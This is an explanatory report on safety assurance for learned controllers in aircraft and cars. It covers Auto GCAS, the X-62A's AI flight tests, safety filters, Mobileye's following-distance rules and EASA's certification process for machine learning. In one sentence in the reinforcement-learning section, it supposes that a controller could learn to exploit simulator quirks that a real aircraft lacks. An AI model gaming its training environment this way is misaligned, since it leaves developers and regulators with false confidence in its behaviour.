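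According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme now aims for a broader set of mathematical assurance tools and plans to demonstrate their value in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal with him, now directs the programme.

Much of the objection about world models doesn't apply to cybersecurity, because a program's code largely defines what the program will do. Attackers can still exploit whatever the model leaves out, such as a hardware flaw or an employee who gives away a password. ARIA has set aside £20 million for the programme's funding call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which dates from 20 May. Each team building a security product can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. AI will verify the products,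 and a separate team will use AI tools to try to break into them, which should expose some of the assumptions that a proof relies on. The latest application round closed on 31 October 2026. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects, and in some rounds it may fund none.

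## Run-time assurance in the F-16 and on the road

With run-time assurance, engineers rely on a trusted monitor instead of a proof about the learned controller. They still need a model of the vehicle, but it only has to predict a short recovery, such as hard braking. The US Air Force has used such a system on its F-16 fighters since 2014, although it supervises human pilots rather than a learned controller. On the road, a monitor also has to track other road users and predict what they might do next.

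### The Simplex design

Engineers call the basic form of run-time assurance the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which can be a neural network or a person, drives or flies the vehicle. A trusted backup controller only has to bring the vehicle to safety, for instance by braking. A monitor checks the vehicle many times a second and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

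Take a car approaching a stopped lorry at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}$$

If the monitor acts every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must take over by 27 metres. If it let the car continue from 26.9 metres, the next check would come at 24.9 metres, which is too late.

The 27-metre figure is correct only if the learned controller holds its speed between checks. If the controller might accelerate at 3 m/s², the monitor has to act by 27.8 metres. The braking rate matters much more. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a monitor set for 8 m/s² would start braking at 27 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at about 49 km/h.

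Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. Developers can therefore retrain a network without verifying the monitor again, which avoids one of the main difficulties with certifying learned software. But the monitor adds cost and more parts that can fail, so they advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job. They also don't regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

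The standards organisation ASTM has turned the design into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. Under this approach, the monitor, the switch and the backup controllers need the most verification. An aircraft can have several backups, such as one each for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and these can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. The first version of F3269 was based on Simplex, and the second allows other ways of correcting a controller.

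### How the F-16 avoids the ground

F-16 pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of direction or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. To prevent them, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) spent nearly three decades working on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

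Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests aircraft, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain. The height needed to recover depends on speed and dive angle. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, with the wings already level, the aircraft loses roughly 300 metres during a 5g pull. At twice the speed, it would lose about four times as much.

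In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

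The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or mid-air refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

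To quantify "do not interfere", researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the system should interrupt only pilots who need it. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft lost at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

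Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports that the test programme made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. It also cites a cost study by a researcher named Mapes, which found that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft and led the Air Force to approve the system. Installation began in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

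In the latest count, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. She gave the figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December. AFRL had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft up to July 2020. Some of the pilots might have recovered without help. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 in an F-16 that lacked the system, then woke up and landed safely. But the system waits until the last moment, so it probably didn't intervene often for pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

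In June 2018 a Taiwanese F-16 hit a mountain during an exercise after controllers on the ground gave faulty guidance, and the pilot died. Taiwan's air force then asked the United States for Auto GCAS at the legislature's request, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so Lockheed Martin had to develop a special computer for them. Two more pilots died after passing out, one in 2020 and one in 2022, and the jets still lacked the system when another disappeared in January 2026. Taiwan's defence minister hopes to finish fitting it by the end of 2027.

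The F-16's record doesn't show that a monitor can make an unreliable controller safe. Auto GCAS backs up trained pilots, who seldom need it, and Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. Suppose a learned controller makes one fatal mistake every 1,000 flight hours and a monitor catches 98% of them. The aircraft would still crash at a rate of

$$10^{-3} \times 0.02 = 2 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

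which is 20,000 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit with the same controller, the monitor could miss only one mistake in a million.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI controllers in dogfights, which are among the most dangerous things a fighter pilot does. The controllers had learned from billions of simulations. Early versions won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots, but they didn't yet follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from damaging the aircraft (Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024)).

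Flights with learned controllers began in December 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 such flights before the dogfights, with two pilots on board who switched between controllers to compare them. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team sometimes changed the flight software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). That would be far too little time to verify a flight controller by the usual methods, so the team needed another way to keep the tests safe.

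Safety came partly from limits programmed into the software and partly from the safety pilots, who could disengage the learned controller independently. Edwards Air Force Base states that they never had to do so during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. On a later flight, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat while the aircraft manoeuvred against a simulated threat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls (U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*).

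These results are encouraging, but they come from few flights. By the $3/n$ rule, even 100 fights without an intervention would be consistent with pilots needing to step in during up to 3% of fights. DARPA's programme manager declined to give the results of the first dogfights because they were classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how severe the test was. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A's tests did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. The safety pilots also had a better chance of staying alert than Uber's operator in Tempe, who kept repeating one route.

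### Changing the action as little as possible

A Simplex monitor leaves the learned controller alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. For a car, this would mean sudden full braking. A safety filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It looks for the action closest to the one the learned controller wants, among those that satisfy a barrier condition, which limits how fast the vehicle may use up its safety margin $h$:

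$$\text{minimise } (u - u_{\text{learned}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

For the car approaching the lorry, $u$ is its acceleration and $h = d - v^2/16$ is the distance left over after a full stop. The condition then works out as

$$u \leq 8\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and the car still travelling at 20 m/s, the filter allows the following.

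| Distance to the lorry | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 30 m | 4 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller commands a constant speed, the filter starts to slow the car gradually at 45 metres. The Simplex monitor would not have intervened until 27 metres. Engineers can make the filter intervene later by raising $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, it starts at 29 metres and brakes much more abruptly.

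In September 2024 a related filter flew on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in which it supervised a human pilot. Their filter doesn't search for the closest safe action, which would take too much computation for an aircraft. Instead it mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share of control is

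$$\lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

when $h$ is positive. If the backup has half the control at a certain margin, it has a quarter at twice that margin and full control when the margin reaches zero.

The pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests. He pulled hard on the stick to exceed 4g, pushed towards an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700, and banked towards a line on the map that the aircraft was not allowed to cross. The filter kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and stopped it from crossing the line. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between him and the backup.

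Singletary and colleagues describe the tests as a complete success. The overshoots were harmless at that height, but they slightly violated a limit the filter was meant to enforce. The proof behind the filter applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a point with eight state variables, flying without wind. The researchers could remove the overshoots by setting the commanded limit slightly lower, but this would give the pilot less freedom.

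These flights did not test the filter on a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined the two only in simulation, where a neural network flew the X-62A and a filter steered it away from another aircraft. A learned controller may be harder to supervise than a pilot, because it could react to the filter's corrections in ways its training never covered. One remedy is to train it with the filter in place, which researchers call shielding. Hobbs and colleagues consider the best way to do this an open question.

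### Finding the last moment

For the car, a short formula gives the last moment at which braking will work. Most vehicles have no such formula, so reachability analysis calculates the last moment at which they can avoid a crash by working backwards from the crash, much as Bak and Tran did with ACAS Xu. Their analysis assumed that the aircraft followed the advice of a fixed set of networks, whereas this one assumes that the vehicle takes the best available action at each step.

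For the car, engineers would make a grid of distances and speeds and mark every point where the car is touching the lorry while still moving. They would then mark every point from which even full braking leads to a marked point a tenth of a second later, and repeat this step until no new points appear. The unmarked points are the states from which the car can still recover, and on a fine enough grid their boundary is the curve $d = v^2/16$.

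The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem engineers call the curse of dimensionality. Suppose the grid has 100 values for each variable and a computer handles a billion points per second.

| System | State variables | Grid points | Time to visit each point once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a lorry | 2 | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| Singletary and colleagues' aircraft model | 8 | 10¹⁶ | 4 months |
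| Their model of a four-rotor drone | 13 | 10²⁶ | 3 billion years |

Auto GCAS simulates one recovery from the aircraft's current state instead of calculating every state from which some recovery is possible. A single simulation takes little computing even with many variables. However, the system may intervene earlier than necessary, because its one manoeuvre may be about to stop working when a different one, such as a turn, would still work later. Designs for other aircraft consider several manoeuvres and intervene only when the last workable one is about to stop working.

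A simulation covers only a limited time, so it has to end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle at a safe height. With such an endpoint, even an untrusted program can generate the recovery path, because the monitor checks each path before the vehicle relies on it. If a new path fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a design that uses a neural network as the backup in this way.

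The monitor still depends on an accurate prediction, and small errors in its estimates of the aircraft's speed or the wind grow over a longer simulated path. To allow for these errors, engineers can calculate a range of possible paths and require all of them to be safe, which makes the monitor intervene earlier.

### A following distance for cars

Unlike terrain, other cars move, and the one ahead can brake at any time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from Intel's Mobileye division, proposed rules for handling this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A monitor can apply the rules to whatever a learned planner suggests.

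The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a rate $a$ until then. It then brakes at a rate $b$ that it can be relied on to achieve. If the cars travel at $v_{\text{rear}}$ and $v_{\text{front}}$, and the front car brakes at $b_{\text{front}}$, the distance has to be at least

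$$d = v_{\text{rear}}\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_{\text{rear}} + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{front}}^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's. For two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 for the front one,

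$$d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

At 20 m/s this is a gap of about 2.2 seconds, slightly more than the two seconds driving instructors commonly teach. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change in assumptions | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car can rely on braking at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| The rear car can rely on only 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 63 m |
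| The front car stops instantly | 68 m |

A car that hits something can stop almost instantly. A car following 43 metres behind would then crash if it braked at 4 m/s², but braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 39 metres, including the distance travelled during the response time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that cars following the rules do not collide along the direction of the lane. The proof is about a model of the cars' motion, so it applies to real cars only if the model's braking rates match theirs.

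*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that the rules aim to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Most drivers don't, so the rules mainly keep a car from causing a crash, and someone can still run into it. The rules are meant to allow assertive but not aggressive driving, and engineers have to choose the numbers that separate the two. If they chose cautious numbers, the car would leave gaps that other drivers would keep filling. Each time someone cut in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, the car would be 23 metres short of its required distance and would have to slow down to restore it.

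### When the monitor has the wrong picture

Like a run-time monitor, Boeing's MCAS software overrode pilots when it measured a dangerous angle of attack. When a sensor reading was false, MCAS overrode them at a safe angle and endangered the aircraft. A faulty navigation unit could similarly make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made the system check the components it relies on and not act if one has failed.

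Switching off is the right response for Auto GCAS because a pilot is still there to fly the aircraft, but it removes the protection when something has already gone wrong. Before the Taiwanese F-16 disappeared in January 2026, its pilot reported that a mission computer failure kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude (FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*). A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from that computer, so it could not have worked either. If a learned controller were flying with no pilot, its backup would need its own source of data.

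On roads, perception is the main difficulty. The F-16 carries a map of the ground, while a car has to find pedestrians and lorries with its sensors, often using another neural network. A monitor that relies on the same network as the learned controller will miss the same pedestrian. Even separate systems can fail together, as at Williston, where neither Autopilot nor the emergency braking system detected the lorry. Distance sensors such as radar and lidar help, because the monitor only has to detect that something is in the way and measure how fast it is moving, without identifying it.

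Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer around controllers that use large general-purpose models. They want perception software to report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when it can't identify an object, so that the monitor doesn't receive a doubtful guess as fact. This is sensible, but the monitor still needs a way to respond to unknown objects, and braking for every one would protect the objects but tire passengers and other drivers.

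### Overrides that cause trouble

Braking to a halt works as a backup only if the car is safe once it has stopped. Another driver may hit a car stopped on a motorway at night, and a train may hit one stopped on a railway crossing. Leaving the lane isn't always safe either. Cruise's robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her while pulling over. Engineers therefore need to account for other road users when they define where a vehicle can safely stay, and the answer can change while the car is moving. A monitor with only one manoeuvre can't adapt to such changes, but each additional manoeuvre needs its own verification and makes choosing between them more complicated.

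Frequent false alarms can make a monitor useless. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, a car brakes hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make 360 of these stops a day, and some would cause rear-end crashes. A learned controller won't switch off an annoying monitor as a pilot might, but the company that runs the cars could loosen the monitor's limits.

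Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift. If a lift door reopens unnecessarily, passengers lose a few seconds, so designers accept many false alarms to avoid closing it on someone. An unnecessary pull-up can ruin a fighter's mission, so the developers of Auto GCAS accepted very few false alarms. Hard braking in traffic is closer to the fighter's case, because a false alarm can injure people, as can a missed hazard.

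Waiting for a second alarm before braking would remove most false alarms if they were independent, but a sensor that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle will often make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. At 20 m/s, the car would travel another 2 metres during that wait, so the monitor would have to raise the first alarm at least 29 metres from the obstacle. A longer wait filters out more errors, but the car travels further before braking. For a one-second delay like the one Uber used in Tempe to be harmless at this speed, the monitor would have to raise the alarm at about 47 metres.

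## Europe's rules for machine learning in aircraft

In aviation, a run-time monitor or a mathematical proof helps an applicant only if the certification authority accepts it as evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has been working out since 2020 what evidence it will accept for systems that learn from data. It has published a development process for neural networks and a draft regulation that is not yet binding. The product that helped to shape the process, a camera system that spots other aircraft, still seems to be waiting for approval.

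### Rules before an accident

EASA began working on rules for machine learning before a learned system in a certified aircraft was likely to cause an accident. It published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 (EASA, 2020). *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project that EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean finished in 2021. It describes Daedalean's products, which had not yet reached the market, as the first avionics based on machine learning.

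EASA gives reasons other than accidents for its rules on machine learning. In guidance from 2021, it argued that assurance had to change because a network's behaviour depends on its training data (Aviation Today, 2021). *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for EASA's rule-making, presents the regulation as a response to the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so it can explain why EASA is now drafting a regulation but not why the agency began work four years earlier. A summary of the whole programme that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific regulators mentions no accidents.

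Earlier accidents may still have had some influence. The 737 MAX was still grounded when EASA published its first roadmap. The 2026 summary warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS would probably have failed that test. But EASA doesn't connect this advice to the MAX, and could have based it on research into how people supervise automation.

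### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to detailed design, then back up through tests that check each stage. For machine learning, EASA and Daedalean added a second V and called the result the W-shaped process. EASA calls the whole approach learning assurance. Because developers can't trace a network's behaviour to written rules, they have to justify the data, the training and the tests instead.

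Cima and colleagues apply this to Daedalean's traffic detector. A camera in the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images, and ordinary software cuts each into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network draws a box around anything in a tile that looks like an aircraft, and assigns each box a category and a confidence value. Ordinary software then links the boxes in successive images into tracks, and estimates each aircraft's position and time to collision. Daedalean could have used machine learning for the tracking too, but ordinary software makes the safety analysis easier.

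The table follows the process, with an illustration from a detector like this one.

| Step | What developers do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the learned part must do, and in what conditions | Find other aircraft in daylight |
| Data management | Collect and label data, and divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing | People draw boxes around aircraft in photographs |
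| Training | Choose measures of performance, train several networks and pick one using the validation set | Compare large and small networks |
| Verification of the trained model | Run the chosen network on the test set and study its failures | Find that it misses small aircraft against hills |
| Implementation | Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer | Store its weights with fewer digits |
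| Verification on the target hardware | Check speed, memory use and accuracy again | Confirm that it still finds the same aircraft |
| Independent check | Confirm that the data met the requirements and that developers used it correctly | Look for test images that leaked into training |

After the last step, developers return to ordinary system engineering and check the complete system against its requirements.

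Implementation needs its own checks because the aircraft's computer is usually very different from the one used for training. The aircraft's computer has to respond in real time, so engineers may round a network's weights or remove some of its connections. Suppose the system reports another aircraft when the network's confidence is at least 0.5. If rounding lowers one confidence value from 0.502 to 0.498, the system no longer reports an aircraft that the tested network found. Developers therefore have to show that the conversion preserves the network's performance, or measure it again on the aircraft's computer.

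### The operational design domain in place of tracing

For a learned system, EASA replaces requirement tracing with a precise description of the conditions the system must handle. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, the agency calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. Since developers can't show which rule produced an output, they can instead show that the input was within the declared conditions and that they tested the network under those conditions.

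For the traffic detector, the proposed conditions include these:

| Condition | Declared range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | One hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset |
| Weather | Good enough to fly by sight |
| Altitude | From 300 feet above the ground to at least 15,000 |
| Pitch | 30° down to 30° up |
| Roll | Up to 60° either way |

The ranges make some gaps in the data easy to find. If developers divide altitude, pitch, roll and the sun's position into ten bands each, they get 10,000 combinations. They can count the images in each one and collect more where there are few. A reviewer can repeat the count without understanding the network.

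But the count covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A detector that misses white gliders over snow can fail even when every listed condition is within range. Tracing code to requirements can't reveal a missing requirement either, but it does expose code that serves no requirement. The operational design domain gives no comparable way to find unwanted behavior that a network has learned.

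Developers also need to decide what belongs in the domain. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) treats this as an open question and proposes deriving the network's domain from a description of how the whole system will be used, with collision avoidance as the example. In service, the system has to detect when it has left its domain, because test results are weak evidence of how it will behave outside. Cima and colleagues therefore include a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs.

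### How many test images a bound needs

EASA wants developers to put a number on how well a network will handle inputs it has never met. Engineers call this a generalisation bound. One way to get it is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the error rate in a random sample is likely to be from the true one. If a fixed network has a true error rate $p$, and makes errors on a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent test samples, then

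$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05. To estimate the error rate to within 0.01, developers need

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

samples. If the network then gets 300 of them wrong, or 1.6%, its true error rate is probably between 0.6% and 2.6%.

The bound holds only if developers fix the network before the test. If they try 1,000 networks on the same test set and keep the best, part of its score may be luck. The simplest correction for this raises the number of samples needed to about 53,000. Cima and colleagues accept that developers may test more than one network this way, but warn that they will lose the guarantee unless they control the process carefully.

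The samples must also be independent. A camera taking ten images a second collects 18,400 in about half an hour, but most will show the same sky and the same few aircraft. An encounter with another aircraft is closer to an independent sample than a single image. If a test team could stage ten different encounters per hour of flight, 18,400 encounters would take 1,840 flight hours.

Even then, an error rate known to within one percentage point isn't precise enough. Each of Daedalean's full images takes at least 54 tiles to cover, so at one image a second the network processes about 194,000 tiles an hour. If it drew a false box in 1% of them, it would produce about 1,900 false boxes an hour. The tracking software reduces this number by ignoring detections that don't persist, but a speck on the lens may cause a false detection that lasts the whole flight. Misses can persist too, because an aircraft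 that is hard to see against a hillside in one image will be hard to see in the next. If misses were independent, a network that missed an aircraft in 5% of images would miss it in five images in a row only about three times in ten million.

Greater precision quickly becomes impractical, because a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. Estimating an error rate to within 0.0001 by this method takes 184 million samples. If the network makes no errors on the test samples, the $3/n$ rule supports an upper limit of 0.0001 after only 30,000. That limit is still 100,000 times higher than one in a billion, and developers must also convert it from errors per sample to failures per flight hour.

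Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical tests alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, and turn to formal verification for the remaining evidence. Nobody can define an aircraft in terms of pixels, so for a camera system more of that evidence has to come from the system around the network. For example, a pilot may also be watching, and another sensor may detect the same aircraft. According to mefby, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within known limits.

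### Four levels of AI

The evidence EASA requires depends on how much damage a failure could do, as with ordinary software, and on how much authority people give the machine. The agency's roadmap has four levels.

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Do not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with perception, analysis or decisions | Make every decision |
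| 2 | Carries out some decisions and actions itself | Oversee it and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with full authority | Step in only when alerted, or not at all |

The same product can fall at either end of this scale, depending on how it is used. Cima and colleagues consider two uses for the traffic detector. In one, it shows other aircraft to the pilot, who decides what to do. In the other, it sends its detections to a fully autonomous flight computer. Both uses could run the same network, but in the second there is no pilot to notice an aircraft that the detector misses.

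On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, NPA 2025-07. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people, and that a second proposal will apply these standards to particular parts of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September.

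The proposal at first limits how critical an AI system's function can be, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It also doesn't let safety-related systems keep learning in service, so developers have to retrain them on the ground and document each update. Further learning in service would also invalidate the mathematical bound.

### Reinforcement learning and automation without a pilot

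EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, extending it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3 systems. The agency asked for comments by 12 August. A concept paper indicates what the agency is likely to require of companies, but it isn't law.

Reinforcement learning matters for control because the system learns by acting, usually in a simulator. There may be no labelled data to inspect, so the developers have to justify the training scenarios instead. They presumably have to justify the simulator too, since a controller can learn to exploit simulated behaviour that a real aircraft doesn't have.

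For Level 3, mefby describes two kinds of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. This works if the alert comes early enough for the person to act, which it did not for the driver of the Xiaomi SU7. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring. Like run-time assurance, which it resembles, this requires that a safe manoeuvre remain available. The concept paper also allows off-the-shelf components such as large language models, but only for functions of limited criticality.

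Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that people can override. He said it expects none until 2050 for systems that people can't override.

### The industry standard and the American approach

A company also needs a detailed, accepted way to show that it has met general rules like EASA's. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, has taken on the task of defining one. It began with a gap analysis, published by EUROCAE (2021), of why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI. The committee's standard for machine learning is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A shared standard would spare a company from preparing two different sets of evidence for the same network.

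The FAA began formal work on the subject around 2022 and has worked in the opposite order from EASA. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance starts with individual applications and leaves general standards for later. The agency and the applicant agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence that product needs. A company with a low-risk product, such as Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, therefore needn't wait for rules that would also suit an autonomous airliner. However, other companies learn less from these agreements, which usually stay between the agency and the applicant. Under EASA's method, everyone knows in advance what to expect, but EASA has to write requirements for products that hardly anyone has built.

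### Waiting for PilotEye

In 2021 Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne announced that they would develop and certify a product called PilotEye. O'Connor reports in *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems* that it would watch for other aircraft and hazards and look for emergency landing sites. The companies expected to announce a price and availability that year.

Existing collision-avoidance equipment relies on the other aircraft carrying compatible equipment. A camera can also detect aircraft without it, and Cima and colleagues propose the detector as a supplement to the existing equipment. The display would mark the detector's targets with different symbols, so that pilots could tell the two sources apart. Pilots could also see a small picture of each target to check that it was an aircraft.

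Approval has taken much longer than the companies hoped. In October 2024 EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the agency's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois also expected the first approvals within 12 months, perhaps starting with a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway, followed by traffic detection. But EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI programme for other regulators lists guidance, research and proposed rules, and no certified product. EASA would presumably have mentioned its first approval there, so PilotEye probably hasn't received one in Europe.

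The missing regulation can't be the only reason, because a company can apply without waiting for it. When existing rules don't cover a new feature, an authority can write a special condition that sets requirements for it. EASA stated in its second roadmap, from May 2023, that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects in this way. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has a similar document, *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, which draws on EASA's 2021 guidance. The applicant then has to produce the evidence from the W-shaped process, including performance on new data and proof that the version on the aircraft behaves like the tested one, and assess what happens when the network is wrong.

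### Should a useful aid have to wait?

The best argument for faster approval is that an imperfect detector can still prevent collisions. Suppose a pilot overlooks 20 of every 100 aircraft that come dangerously close. A detector that misses 30% of them would be too unreliable to use alone, but if its misses are independent of the pilot's, the two together would miss only 6.

The pilot may also start to rely on the detector and look out of the window less. If the pilot now overlooks 50 of the 100, the combined figure rises to 15, which is still an improvement. If the pilot overlooks 80, it rises to 24, and the pilot would have been safer without the detector. These numbers are invented, but they show that the network's error rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the aid is worth having.

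The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. It told Halldale that the label "AI" doesn't justify less control or understanding. EASA also says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but acknowledges that some applications reduce existing risks.

EASA's June concept paper proposes a compromise called net safety benefit. As mefby explains, certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, subject to a decision by a dedicated board at the agency. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or lower a system's assurance level below a set minimum.

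If EASA's floor allows a move from level C to level D, the credit could spare some applicants much of the hardest work, because the tracing problem no longer prevents compliance at level D.

The proposal can be compatible with the demand that safety expectations not change, because what matters to passengers is the risk of the whole flight, and a pilot with a moderately reliable detector may be safer than one with none. But this holds only if the estimated benefit is right, and the company seeking the credit will often supply the estimate. Boeing's optimistic assumption about pilots lowered the hazard rating of MCAS, and an optimistic estimate of benefit could similarly lower an assurance level.

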